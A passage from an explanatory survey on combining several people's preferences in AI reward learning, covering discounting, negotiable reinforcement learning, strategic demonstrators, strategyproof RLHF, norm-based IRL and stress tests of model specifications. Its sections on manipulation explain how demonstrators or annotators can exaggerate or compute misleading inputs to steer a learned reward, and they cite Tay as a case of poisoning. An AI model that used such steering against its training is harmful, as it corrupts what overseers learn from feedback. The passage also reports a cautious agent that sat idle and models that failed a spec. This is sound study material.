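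Pitis illustrates the problem with someone who can work or play each day. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Always working has a total value of 3.00. Playing today and working from tomorrow is worth 3.20, so the person plays. The calculation is the same every day, so the person never works. Constant play is worth 1.00, the lowest value among the options Pitis considers.

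The solution is to carry the first day's discounting forward by multiplying each objective's weight by its discount factor at every step:

| Steps taken | Weight on work | Weight on play | Weighted value of work | Weighted value of play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.270 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.243 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.219 | 0.063 |

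The person now plays once and then works, as planned. But the same action in the same situation has a different value each day, so the combined reward depends on history even though neither of the original rewards does. The program only has to store one extra number per objective, not the whole history.

This solution is harder to accept if the two objectives belong to Ana and Ben. Ana's weight is nearly six times Ben's after three steps and about 357 times his after ten. On the first day, Ben may care very little about the tenth, but when the tenth day comes he will care about it as much as he cared about the first. The assistant keeps to its plan by ignoring this change. Economists call this a first-period dictatorship, and Pitis regards it as a strong argument against using strict consistency to set long-run policy.

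Pitis therefore suggests two compromises. The program can reset the weights every N steps, or mix the old weights with fresh ones at each step. In a numerical example of mixing, the person gradually comes to value occasional play instead of daily play. If the old weights have no influence, the person plays for the first five days and then every tenth day, which is worth 2.635 by the first day's standards. If the old weights make up 90 per cent of the mixture, the person plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 3.105. Following the original plan for ever is worth 3.200. In this example, the person's later preferences can influence decisions without much loss by the original standards.

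The hospital could avoid the problem by using one discount factor for everyone. Pitis considers whether there might be an objective rate to justify this, but leaves the question open. Without an objective rate, the hospital would replace Ben's attitude to the future with its own.

### People who expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) removes that assumption. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. They could agree to split the cake, or to give it all to Alice if it looks red and all to Bob if it looks green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from the second agreement, so both prefer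 it to splitting.

A robot that gives Alice's and Bob's utilities fixed weights after seeing the cake can't carry out this agreement. Critch proves that a policy is Pareto-optimal, judged by each person's own beliefs at the start, only if the weights change like this:

current weight = starting weight × probability the person gave to the observations so far

The policy must also use each person's own beliefs to estimate how well an action would serve them. If everyone has the same beliefs, all the weights change by the same factor, so they stay fixed relative to each other, as Harsanyi's do.

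Suppose Ana puts the chance of a night without an alarm at 50 per cent, and Ben puts it at 90 per cent. If both weights start at 1, three quiet nights change Ana's to 0.5³ = 0.125 and Ben's to 0.9³ = 0.729. These are the same figures as in the discounting example, but here the change can reverse. An alarm on the fourth night would make the weights almost equal again, at 0.0625 and 0.0729.

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tested an agent of this kind on a simulated frozen lake. One person wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed its moves would always succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed one move in five would fail. When moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. When the ice was slippery, the first failed move permanently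 cut the first person's weight to zero, because that person had considered such a failure impossible. The losing person's estimate of their future reward also fell sharply once the agent's choice was clear. Desai and colleagues warn that people in this position may want to stop cooperating.

The argument that this is fair rests on consent, since Alice and Bob both prefer the bet to splitting the cake. A robot that refused to carry it out would leave both worse off by their own estimates. But they can't both be right to expect a utility of 27, because the bet yields a total of 30 whoever wins. Splitting the cake would yield 40. Pitis argues that when the machine has better information than the people it serves, honouring their separate beliefs is socially wasteful, and that reconciling them would be better. The machine would then judge every plan by one set of probabilities and keep the weights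 fixed.

Changing the weights this way also makes the influence of people's values depend on how accurate their beliefs are. Critch points out that the machine acts as if it were unsure whether it was in a world where Alice's beliefs are true and her wishes ought to count, or one where the same holds for Bob. But a run of quiet nights is only evidence about alarms, and doesn't show that Ben's wishes matter more than Ana's. The bet seems defensible between two companies that understood and accepted its terms. It is much harder to defend on a ward, where a frightened patient who overestimated the risk of an alarm would lose influence over her own care without having agreed to the bet.

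Using the method with IRL would also require the assistant to separate people's beliefs from their values. If Ben turns off the camera, it may be because he cares little about safety or because he thinks falls are rare. Critch lists learning both beliefs and values as future work. Critch also accepts that Pareto optimality isn't enough for a fair agreement, since a policy that serves only Alice can be Pareto-optimal.

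### Which kinds of consistency can hold together

The hospital wanted constant value weights, the same aggregation rule in every domain, the same treatment for similar cases, and plans that change only when the assistant learns something. The table shows which methods achieve the last two. In every row, the assistant applies the same kind of rule in every domain.

| Method | Like cases alike? | Plans change only with new information? | Main cost |
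|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin within each domain | Yes | Yes, for single decisions | Everyone can lose |
| Maximin on totals | Only if results in other domains count as a difference | Yes, if the assistant remembers them and nothing is left to chance | It must foresee later decisions |
| Sum, with equal discounting and shared beliefs | Yes | Yes | One person may get nothing |
| Sum recalculated each day, with unequal discounting | Yes | No | Plans reverse |
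| Weights that follow discount factors | Only if elapsed time counts as a difference | Yes | Early preferences control later decisions |
| Weights that follow predictions | Only if past observations count as a difference | Yes | Poor predictors lose influence |

None of these methods requires a patient's own value weights to change, as long as the patient discounts all values at the same rate. If Ana discounted safety by a factor of 0.9 and privacy by 0.5, she could keep to her plans only if her relative weights on the two drifted, as the weights on work and play did.

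The assistant can meet all four demands at once if it adds up the patients' rewards with a constant weight on each patient, and the patients share one discount factor and one set of beliefs. The scores also need common units across domains, which requires the cross-domain comparisons described earlier. These conditions are demanding, and the experiments provide little evidence of how well an assistant could meet them. Desai and colleagues used one frozen lake and Alamdari and colleagues used one group of warehouses, so neither test moved an agent from one domain to another.

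Even under these conditions, Ben may never get a turn if the hospital decides by the sum. To guarantee him one, the hospital has to let his past losses affect later decisions, so two patients in the same situation today may get different treatment because of what happened last week. Most people would probably accept past losses as a relevant difference. The hospital would still have to say in advance which parts of the past count, because no two cases would be alike if every detail counted.

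## Demonstrators who exaggerate to steer the result

Suppose a car learns how fast to drive by averaging the speeds of its two owners. Ana drives at 60, and Ben wants the car to drive at 50. If Ben drives at 50 himself, the car drives at 55. If he drives at 40, the car drives at 50, as he wants. Ana can respond by driving at 80, which raises the average to 60, and Ben can respond by going slower still. If they end up at their limits, and those are 30 for Ben and 80 for Ana, the car returns to 55, but the gap between their recorded speeds is 50 instead of 10. The outcome now depends on how far each of them will exaggerate. If Ben won't go below 40, for example, the car drives at 60, as Ana wants.

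Most of the methods described so far allow for people's mistakes, but not for mistakes that people make on purpose.

### One robot and several people

In the assistance game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, one person and one robot share the person's reward, so the person gains by teaching the robot well. Fickinger and colleagues extend this to a multi-principal assistance game, in which one robot serves N people with different rewards. They mainly study a version with three steps:

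1. Each person i has a reward function Rᵢ that the robot doesn't know.
2. Each person provides one trajectory, τᵢ.
3. The robot feeds all the trajectories into its learning method, g, and acts on the result.

The robot tries to maximise the sum of everyone's true rewards. Each person cares only about their own, and so chooses the trajectory τᵢ that maximises

expected Rᵢ(g(τ₁, …, τ_N))

A method is "straightforward" if everyone has a demonstration that serves them best whatever the others do. Allan Gibbard proved in 1978 that, under a technical condition, there are only two kinds of straightforward method, and lotteries between them. In one kind, only two outcomes are possible, so people can do no better than support the one they prefer. In the other, one person chooses from a fixed menu. Gibbard was writing about voting, but his theorem covers any process in which each person picks from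 a finite list and the picks jointly determine the outcome. Fickinger and colleagues point out that choosing a demonstration fits this description.

The theorem assumes that people may have any preferences. If everyone has one ideal speed and likes other speeds less the further they are from it, the car can avoid the problem by using the median. Suppose a third owner drives at 55. The median is 55 whether Ben drives at 50 or at 40, so he gains nothing by exaggerating. Fickinger and colleagues don't rely on this solution because rewards in real tasks often have several peaks. A patient might like both close watching and an empty room but hate the option in between, the sensor.

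### Computing the best lie

Some voting rules are open to manipulation in principle, but finding a profitable lie could take too much computation to be practical. This offers no protection for IRL methods that match feature counts. As explained earlier, a pooled maximum entropy model reproduces the average of everyone's counts, so a dishonest demonstrator should aim for

N × (counts they want from the robot) − (sum of the other people's counts)

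For Ben, this is 2 × 50 − 60 = 40. If no trajectory has exactly the right counts, a program can look for the closest one. Fickinger and colleagues write this search as a least-squares problem with linear constraints, which a computer can solve in polynomial time (the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). The liar has to know the robot's method and what the others demonstrated. The program also minimises the distance between feature counts, which is only a proxy for the liar's own reward.

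Fickinger and colleagues tested an earlier version of this program on a 5 × 6 grid with three features and two people, who each had 40 steps. The second person's feature weights were 0.9, 1 and 0, and their best demonstration depended on what the first person valued. When the first person cared only about the first feature, the second did best by behaving honestly. When the first person cared only about the third feature, which was worth nothing to the second, the program found a misleading route that served the second person better than an honest one.

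People can find such tactics without a program. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter, and pranksters took less than a day to teach it to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues note that the pranksters sent extreme messages and sent an extreme number of them. Both tactics would also shift an average of feature counts.

### Demonstrations with consequences

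Ben has to put up with driving at 40 while he misleads the car. The remedy that Fickinger and colleagues propose relies on this kind of cost. They call a mechanism "collegial" if people obtain enough of their reward through their own actions while demonstrating. Each person then maximises

β × Rᵢ(τᵢ) + expected Rᵢ(g(τ₁, …, τ_N))

Here β is how much the demonstration's own consequences matter relative to those of the robot's behaviour. It is unrelated to the earlier β, which measured how reliably people choose. Suppose Ben loses one point for each unit by which the speed of a trip differs from 50. If he drives at 40 in the demonstration, he loses 10β points there but loses 5 fewer when the car drives, so he gains by lying only if β is below 0.5.

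The general result is that if rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M, every mechanism is straightforward when β is greater than M. This is probably because a suboptimal demonstration loses the person at least one point, multiplied by β, while the robot can bring them at most M points in return. Fickinger and colleagues give no proof, and this reasoning works only for a single decision. M limits the reward at each step, so over T steps a lie could gain up to T × M points, and β might have to exceed that. For rewards that aren't whole numbers, their threshold is M divided by the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and their next best, which is very large if someone is almost indifferent between the two. In a grid-world test, the strategic person had reason to be honest only when β was above 100. The robot's policy then brought the two people a much higher total reward.

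A smaller β can still help. Suppose three patients vote on three plans, ties are broken at random, and each patient's scores for the plans add up to one. A patient can gain by lying only when the other two vote for different plans, neither of them that patient's favourite. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie worth 1/3 on average, while a vote for the second choice makes that plan win. With β = 0, a patient who scores the plans at 0.6, 0.4 and 0 gains by lying, because 0.4 is more than 1/3. With β = 1, a patient also receives the plan they vote for, so an honest vote is worth 0.6 + 0.33 = 0.93 and a lie is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Across all possible scores, the share of patients who could gain by lying falls from 1/3 to 1/9, and those who remain are close to indifferent between their top two plans.

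Even honest votes of this kind reveal only favourites, so they would never identify a compromise that nobody ranks first, such as Ana and Ben's. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose a second mechanism, in which people take turns choosing actions and each person receives an action's reward only the first time they choose it. Impatient people start with their favourite and work down, which reveals their whole ranking. With m actions, the best possible total is at most on the order of √(m log m) times what this mechanism achieves on average. But the robot chooses at random about half the time.

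The remedy also fails to deter exaggeration that requires no sacrifice. In the earlier hospital example, Ben normally chooses an empty room on 88 per cent of nights, and his lapses are part of the evidence about how strongly he feels. If he took more care and chose it on 399 nights in 400, the maximum entropy model would infer that he prefers it to the compromise by 6 points instead of 2. Tripling his scores was enough to make the utilitarian sum select an empty room. Ben would gain influence by getting his favourite option more often, so a high β would encourage him to exaggerate.

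### One demonstration, many decisions

The remedy looks even weaker when a reward learned in one domain sets policy in many others. In the earlier version of their paper, Fickinger and colleagues note that people give relatively less weight to their demonstrations when the robot acts more often. Extending this point to several domains is an inference, not a result they report.

Suppose the car makes K trips at the speed it learned from one demonstration by each owner, and each trip matters to Ben as much as his own drive. Driving at 40 loses him 10 points once and saves him 5K points over the later trips, so he gains by lying if there are at least three trips. In the voting example, the share of patients who could gain by lying becomes K / (3(K + 2)). This is 11 per cent for one later decision, 28 per cent for ten and 33 per cent for a hundred. The last figure is almost as high as it would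 be if demonstrations had no consequences. A transferable reward is attractive mainly because a few demonstrations can guide many decisions, and this also keeps β small.

Each person has less influence in a larger group. With N drivers in the average, Ben's exaggeration moves the car's speed by only 10/N, so a single driver has little to gain by exaggerating when the model is trained on 110 million trips. The incentive remains on a ward of two or ten patients. Members of a larger group could also agree to exaggerate together.

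A demonstrator who lies can also lose out, depending on how the system uses the learned reward. If the car relies on Ben's own record when he travels alone, it will drive him at 40, and he will lose 10 points on each such trip, twice what he gains on a shared one. A designer could therefore discourage exaggeration by using each person's inferred reward to serve that person individually in some domains. This won't help with annotators who compare a chatbot's answers but never use the chatbot.

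### Tactical answers to comparisons

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic agents once they understand the aggregation rule. On the ward of ten patients, for example, plan B wins 65 per cent of its comparisons and plan A wins 60 per cent, so the reward model ranks plan B first. If two of the six patients who prefer plan A falsely claim to prefer plan C to plan B, plan B's share drops to 55 per cent and plan A wins.

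Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that methods which infer each person's reward and then add them up can also be manipulated. In their example, one annotator values only the first of two features and the other values only the second. Answer a provides half a unit of each, and answer b provides three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. If both annotators report honestly, answer a wins by a total of 1 to 0.75. If the first annotator pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, answer b wins and their own score rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The team gives a similar example for maximin. In the worst case, a single annotator can reduce the total reward almost to zero by falsely claiming to care about a feature nobody values.

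A method is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k annotators, any strategy-proof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total value in the worst case, or 1 per cent with 100 annotators. Suppose each annotator has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, while a shared second choice is worth nearly 1 to everybody, for a total of nearly k. By Gibbard's theorem, a strategy-proof method must follow one person, stick to a fixed pair of answers or draw lots between such rules, so it can miss the shared choice and pick one annotator's favourite, for a total of about 1.

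Their own method gets a better result by allowing a small incentive to lie. It estimates each annotator's weights, takes the median for each feature and chooses a policy that does well under a cautious estimate of these medians. The possible gain from lying shrinks as each annotator answers more questions. However, the proof assumes that a policy can set each feature independently of the others. In the hospital, the assistant could then provide 10 units of safety and 10 of privacy on the same night, so Ana and Ben would have no reason to disagree.

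The team's claim that the method approaches the best total also holds only if the median is close to the average. If 60 per cent of patients gave background music a weight of 0.1 and the rest gave it −1, the median would be 0.1 and the average −0.34. The assistant would play music no matter how many patients it asked. The paper contains proofs but no experiments.

Another approach, proposed in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), limits how much a group can gain by misreporting. The paper assumes that each group cares only about how often the model gives its favourite answer. Under the proposed method, a group still does best by naming its true favourite.

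### Checking answers and charging for influence

Honesty is easier to reward when someone can check the answers later. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, consider drivers who report whether a road is congested. The platform later checks their reports against road sensors and gives accurate drivers more weight. Hao and Duan prove that truthful reporting is then each driver's best strategy. In experiments on fine-tuning language models, they also report better results than existing schemes achieve. However, a platform could not use sensors to check a report of how much Ben values his privacy.

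Payments don't require a correct answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes methods of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) type, which charge people for the effect of their reports on others. Ana would get 8 points if the assistant served only her. When Ben reports honestly, it chooses the compromise and she gets 6, so he pays the 2 points she loses and keeps 4 of his 6. If he triples his scores, it chooses an empty room and she gets 2. He then pays 6 and keeps only 2 of his 8, so lying no longer helps him. However, the hospital would have to convert points into money, and the same charge would deter a poor patient more than a rich one.

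### Voting on each question

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies two methods that need neither checks nor payments. One is to hold a separate vote between two answers on every question the system will face. Each vote counts only which answer a person prefers, so nobody can gain by exaggerating how much they care. Even when everyone votes honestly, though, the results of separate votes can contradict each other in the way List and Pettit described.

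The other method is a random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and does what that person would want. Ana and Ben then have no reason to lie, because each person's report matters only if that person is chosen. But, as with a coin toss, their total would average 10 points instead of the compromise's 12. The loss can be arbitrarily large when a few people care strongly about something and most people mildly prefer the opposite.

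Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that ordinary RLHF is strategy-proof if annotators answer without error and the questions in training match those in use. This is compatible with the ward example because their model chooses between two options probabilistically, whereas the ward's assistant always picks the plan with the highest score, which gives patients a reason to misreport how they rank the other plans.

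The team measured how much welfare a random dictatorship loses in practice, using people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers. In all four datasets, the random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the highest possible total welfare. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which features were good and differed in how strongly they felt. In the language-model data, which came from 2,387 people, some people would have been better off with answers picked at random than under the random dictatorship, but the same was true of the policy with the highest total welfare. The team calculated these losses from recorded choices and did not test whether people would lie under other methods.

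## Systems that keep more than one objective

Ben can gain by exaggerating because his evidence and Ana's go into one objective, which then settles many later decisions. Some designers keep the objectives separate and let the situation determine which one applies. Others keep several candidate rewards until they know more, or have the system follow norms that people have agreed on or written down.

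### Norms that depend on the situation

A household robot should respect privacy when it enters a bathroom that someone may be using, but it can go into the kitchen freely. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, use this example to introduce context-sensitive norm IRL (CNIRL). Their method learns a separate reward function for each norm, together with an activation function that scores how relevant each norm is at the moment. The scores add up to one, and the agent acts on

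R(s, c) = a₀(s, c)R₀(s) + a₁(s, c)R₁(s) + … + a_K(s, c)R_K(s)

Here R₀ is the reward for the task, R₁ to R_K are the rewards for the norms, and each a is an activation score. The state is s, and the context c covers facts that affect the norms but that the agent can't change, such as whether a guest is thirsty. In another version, the agent uses only the reward with the highest activation score.

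The program doesn't need demonstrations labeled with norms. It fits the rewards and the activation function together to make the demonstrators' choices as probable as possible under the exponential formula. If one norm's reward explains an action much better than the others do, the fit raises that norm's score in contexts like the one where the action occurred.

Adding the context to the state and learning a single reward would take much longer. Ten true-or-false facts give 1,024 contexts, and the time for each step grows with the square of the number of states, so each step would take about a million times as long. CNIRL instead repeats the smaller calculation, without the context in the state, once for each norm. This saves time because there are usually far fewer norms than contexts, as Wang, Guo and colleagues observed in *Developing Ethical Agents via Context-Sensitive Modular Inverse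 Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier poster on the project.

In one test, a simulated waiter crossed a 15 × 15 room to the kitchen while guests began wanting drinks or snacks at random times. It was supposed to serve the nearest guest in need and otherwise keep clear of everyone. After training on 500 trajectories from a simulated expert, it behaved much as the expert did. In another test, a supply car followed a faster marathon runner. If the runner stopped at a supply point, the car had to get there within four time steps, but it had to stay away if the runner went straight past. The car eventually helped as reliably as the expert.

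The car's failures came from confusing the two situations. At first it never approached the runner, so it never got in the way. As it learned to help, it also began to approach when the runner wanted to pass, and these interruptions became fairly rare only after several hundred rounds of training. In an easier version with one supply point, CNIRL never interrupted the runner, while maximum entropy IRL did not learn to interrupt less often.

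In both tests, the program received correct information about who needed help. Guo and colleagues did not test faulty information, but the hospital example shows how much harm it could do. Suppose the assistant has one reward for safety and one for privacy, and an alarm should raise the activation of safety to 0.9. Close watching then scores 9 and staying out scores 1. If the assistant misses the alarm and gives the 0.9 to privacy, it stays out, which is the worst choice. If it is unsure and gives each 0.5, it chooses the compromise, which scores 6 whether or not there was an alarm.

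CNIRL also assumes that the agent's actions never change the context, but a hospital assistant could change it by sending visitors away. The simulated experts all gave the norms the same priority in the same situation, whereas Ana and Ben would activate different norms in the same room on the same night. An assistant that served both would therefore still need an aggregation rule.

### Switching between two policies

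A system can also switch between whole policies. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) describes an IBM project that did this in the video game Pac-Man. The player collects dots and avoids ghosts, but after swallowing a capsule it can briefly eat the ghosts for 200 points each. The team treated not eating ghosts as a social norm that the program had to learn from examples.

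One policy simply maximised the game score. For the other, the program used IRL to learn a reward from 100 games by a simulated player that avoided eating ghosts and moved at random 3 per cent of the time. A contextual bandit then chose between the policies at every step. A bandit algorithm learns by trial and error which of several options pays best, and a contextual one takes the current situation into account. Here the only information it had about the situation was the distance to the nearest ghost that Pac-Man could eat. Its payoff was

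λ × (reward learned from the examples) + (1 − λ) × (game reward)

where both rewards include what the player can expect later in the game.

Used alone, the score-seeking policy averaged 1,676 points a game, while the norm-abiding policy averaged 1,269 and ate only 0.03 ghosts a game. With moderate values of λ, the bandit learned to use the score-seeking policy while no ghost was edible, since the player could not break the norm then, and to switch to the norm-abiding policy as soon as one became edible. The team combined policies instead of merging the rewards or mixing the two kinds of example because this lets an observer see which policy is in control at each step.

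However, the bandit still maximises a weighted sum, and a person has to choose λ. A small change in λ can reverse the behaviour. The agent ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or lower and almost none when it was above 0.22. The learned weights explain most of this reversal. After rescaling, eating a ghost loses the agent about 930 points under the learned reward and earns it 200 in the game, so the two cancel when λ is about 0.18. A designer who set λ slightly too low would get an agent that ignored the norm almost completely.

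The experiment did not include cases where the bandit misidentified the context. If the bandit failed to detect that a ghost had become edible, it would leave the score-seeking policy in control when that policy was most likely to break the norm. The record of which policy was in use would help people find the mistake afterwards but wouldn't prevent it. The team also expects real demonstrators to follow different versions of the norm, and leaves that problem for later work.

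### Keeping two conflicting rewards

Switching helps only if the system can identify which objective applies. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) considers a system that can't. Alice says she wants avocado toast, but she almost always eats cake. Learning from her words gives high confidence that she prefers toast, while learning from her behaviour gives high confidence that she prefers cake. She may have mentioned toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation.

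The standard way to combine evidence is to multiply the probabilities that the two sources imply. If the sources contradict each other, every possible reward then looks extremely improbable, and rescaling the results is likely to produce nonsense. Krasheninnikov and colleagues instead spread the probability over a wider range of rewards. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), works like this:

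1. The program picks a random share b between 0 and 1.
2. It simulates a set of trajectories. Each one follows the first reward with probability b and the second reward otherwise.
3. It fits a single reward to the whole set with a form of maximum entropy IRL.
4. It repeats these steps with new shares, which gives a collection of possible rewards.

Step 3 uses the same kind of pooling that went wrong for Ana and Ben, but repeats it many times with different mixtures and keeps all the results. Each reward in the collection leads to a mixture of the behaviours that the two original rewards produce, so acting on any of them is never worse, judged by the true reward, than acting on the worse of the two originals. If both originals produce the same behaviour in some respect, so does every reward in the collection. The agent can therefore act with confidence where the sources agree, but this doesn't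 help if both are wrong in the same way.

Mixing behaviour can leave out compromises. Suppose Ana's answers to questions imply weights of 0.8 for safety and 0.2 for privacy, while her behaviour at night implies the reverse. MIRD would consider close watching, an empty room and mixtures of the two, but it would give almost no place to the sensor. A variant called MIRD-IF allows for the possibility that each source is right about some features and wrong about others. It simulates behaviour under every combination of the weights:

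| Safety weight | Privacy weight | Best course |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | Watch closely |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | Compromise |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Compromise |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | Stay out |

The collection now covers the compromise as well, but the assistant has more possibilities to allow for and so has less guidance about what to do.

To act under this uncertainty, the agent estimates how much each action would reduce the reward it could still obtain later under each reward function in the collection, compared with doing nothing. It averages these losses and subtracts a multiple of the average from the action's value. The agent can therefore begin a plan that may have large effects, but it tends to stop before a step that would rule out something the person might want.

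Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen with a limited supply of flour. The agent could turn flour into dough and dough into cake or toast, or it could use the flour for pasta, and it couldn't undo any of these steps. When one reward favoured cake and the other toast, the ideal was to make dough and wait. Adding the two rewards failed whenever the toast reward was larger, because the agent made toast. The larger reward was least likely to determine the agent's behaviour under MIRD and MIRD-IF.

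With some settings, this caution led the agent to do nothing, although dough would have been useful under either reward. The maximum entropy step had sometimes given dough a negative value, much as it gave negative weights to safety and privacy when it pooled Ana's and Ben's choices. The team reports which outcomes were most common over five runs, but not how much reward the agent lost by waiting.

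Another test showed that the right amount of caution depends on how the sources went wrong. Both rewards mildly favoured pasta, but one strongly favoured cake and the other toast. MIRD made the flour into dough, which ruled out pasta, while MIRD-IF kept the flour. Making dough was right if at least one of the rewards was correct as a whole, but keeping the flour was right if the strong preferences for cake and toast might both be errors.

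The agent could also ask the user what they prefer. In another of the team's examples, an assistant is booking a flight for Alice, who says she wants the shortest one but has usually chosen cheap ones. The options are $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one. Any of the four could be best, depending on how she weighs money against time, so the assistant should ask her before booking. The team proposes such questions but did not test them.

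Asking questions helps the assistant tell which reward is right here because both are guesses about what one person wants. If one reward were Ana's and the other Ben's, both could be correct, and no answer would show which to discard. The assistant might put off choosing between them all night and still have to choose.

### Norms that fit a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that even one person's preferences may be the wrong thing to aim at. In their view, people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences change with experience, company and context. A learned reward can be adequate for a narrow task such as buying groceries, where people trade quality against cost. But it is unlikely to work across very different tasks, and it gives no guidance when someone's preferences change or when they want to harm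 somebody.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that developers already rely on something other than preferences. Annotators of language-model answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than report what they would personally enjoy, and these judgements are evidence about how an assistant ought to behave. The researchers conclude that a system should meet the standards appropriate to its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, for example, while a good general assistant should admit when it is unsure what someone values, leave hard choices to that person and refuse to harm others on their behalf.

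For systems that affect many people, they propose that the stakeholders negotiate these standards. They call this approach contractualist, after theories that base moral and political rules on agreement. They expect people to agree much more easily on a limited set of norms than on a scale that ranks every outcome and compares everyone's preferences. For example, most users might enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories. Adding up their enjoyment would favour allowing it, but an agreed rule could give copyright holders a veto.

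If people still fail to agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a system could follow norms the parties would hypothetically accept. If a system's decisions barely affect anyone but its user, each person could have their own system, which would suit Ana and Ben in separate rooms. Where one person's system can seriously harm others, they hope people will at least negotiate minimum safety standards.

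Norms conflict too, and someone has to rank them. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, supports role-based standards but observes that nurses may be trained to focus on holistic care and speaking up for patients, and physicians on accurate diagnosis and treatment. If Ben asks to have the camera turned off, an assistant in the nurse's role might comply, while one in the physician's role might keep monitoring him. The hospital would settle much of the dispute by deciding which role the assistant has. Both professions accept general principles such as respecting a patient's autonomy and acting for the patient's good, but these two principles conflict in Ben's case.

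A specific norm can help without settling everything. If the hospital forbids filming any patient who has refused, close watching is ruled out in the shared room, but the assistant must still choose between the sensor and an empty room. Asking what Ana and Ben would agree to doesn't avoid the problem, because predicting their agreement takes the same information as a bargaining rule.

A defender of role norms could answer that the hospital can publish its ranking, give reasons for it and change it after a complaint. This makes the ranking easier to challenge than weights hidden in a reward model, but the hospital still needs a ranking. The negotiations could also be unequal. Li points out that the results may depend on whether a community has the institutions to hold them, so this approach could add to existing inequalities.

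### When written principles conflict

Developers of language models already write down norms. In constitutional AI, a model judges possible answers against a list of principles, and the developer uses those judgements as training data. OpenAI's Model Spec combines broad principles with more specific rules. The review *Mind the Gap* (2026) explains that when principles conflict or leave gaps, annotators and training algorithms have to determine which principle comes first.

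Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this kind on hand, reported in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They took 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. In one request, a manager with a board meeting in 30 minutes asks for a paragraph claiming, without caveats, that moving to the cloud is guaranteed to halve IT costs. The team added versions in which the user leans towards one value, which brought the total to over 410,000 scenarios, and then reduced these to a varied set of 300,000.

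Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). At least two models differed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios (about 73 per cent), and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 (about 23 per cent). Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Gemini emphasised emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency.

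Models from different companies may differ simply because their developers want different things. The more revealing comparison is between five OpenAI models trained to follow the same specification. Three models from different companies judged whether their answers complied with it, and the majority verdict counted. An answer failed if the verdict was "non-compliant" or "ambiguous". The team sampled 1,000 scenarios from each group:

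| Scenarios | All five models complied | At least one failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

More varied answers make it more likely that at least one will fail, so the last column is the most informative. If five models give very different answers and none complies, the specification may not permit any good answer. In the OpenAI scenarios, the rate at which all five models failed rose from 0.7 to 9.7 per cent as disagreement between them increased. Some high-disagreement scenarios involved principles that directly contradicted each other. In others, all five models passed with very different answers, so the specification gave no reason to prefer one over another.

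The judges also disagreed about what the specification meant, so the failure rate depends heavily on who interprets it. Any two judges gave the same verdict only about 70 per cent of the time. If one judge's objection had been enough to count as a failure, the failure rate in the high-disagreement scenarios would have been 49.4 per cent instead of 9.7. The team designed the scenarios to force conflicts, so these rates don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and later models or specifications may do better.

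### Ranking values in context

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) argues that a constitution gives a model no way to decide which relevant principle should take priority in a particular context. The paper suggests asking the public. It defines a value as something a person looks for when making a choice and cares about for its own sake. For someone picking a restaurant to reconnect with a friend, an intimate setting counts as a value, but the restaurant being open does not, even though it is necessary.

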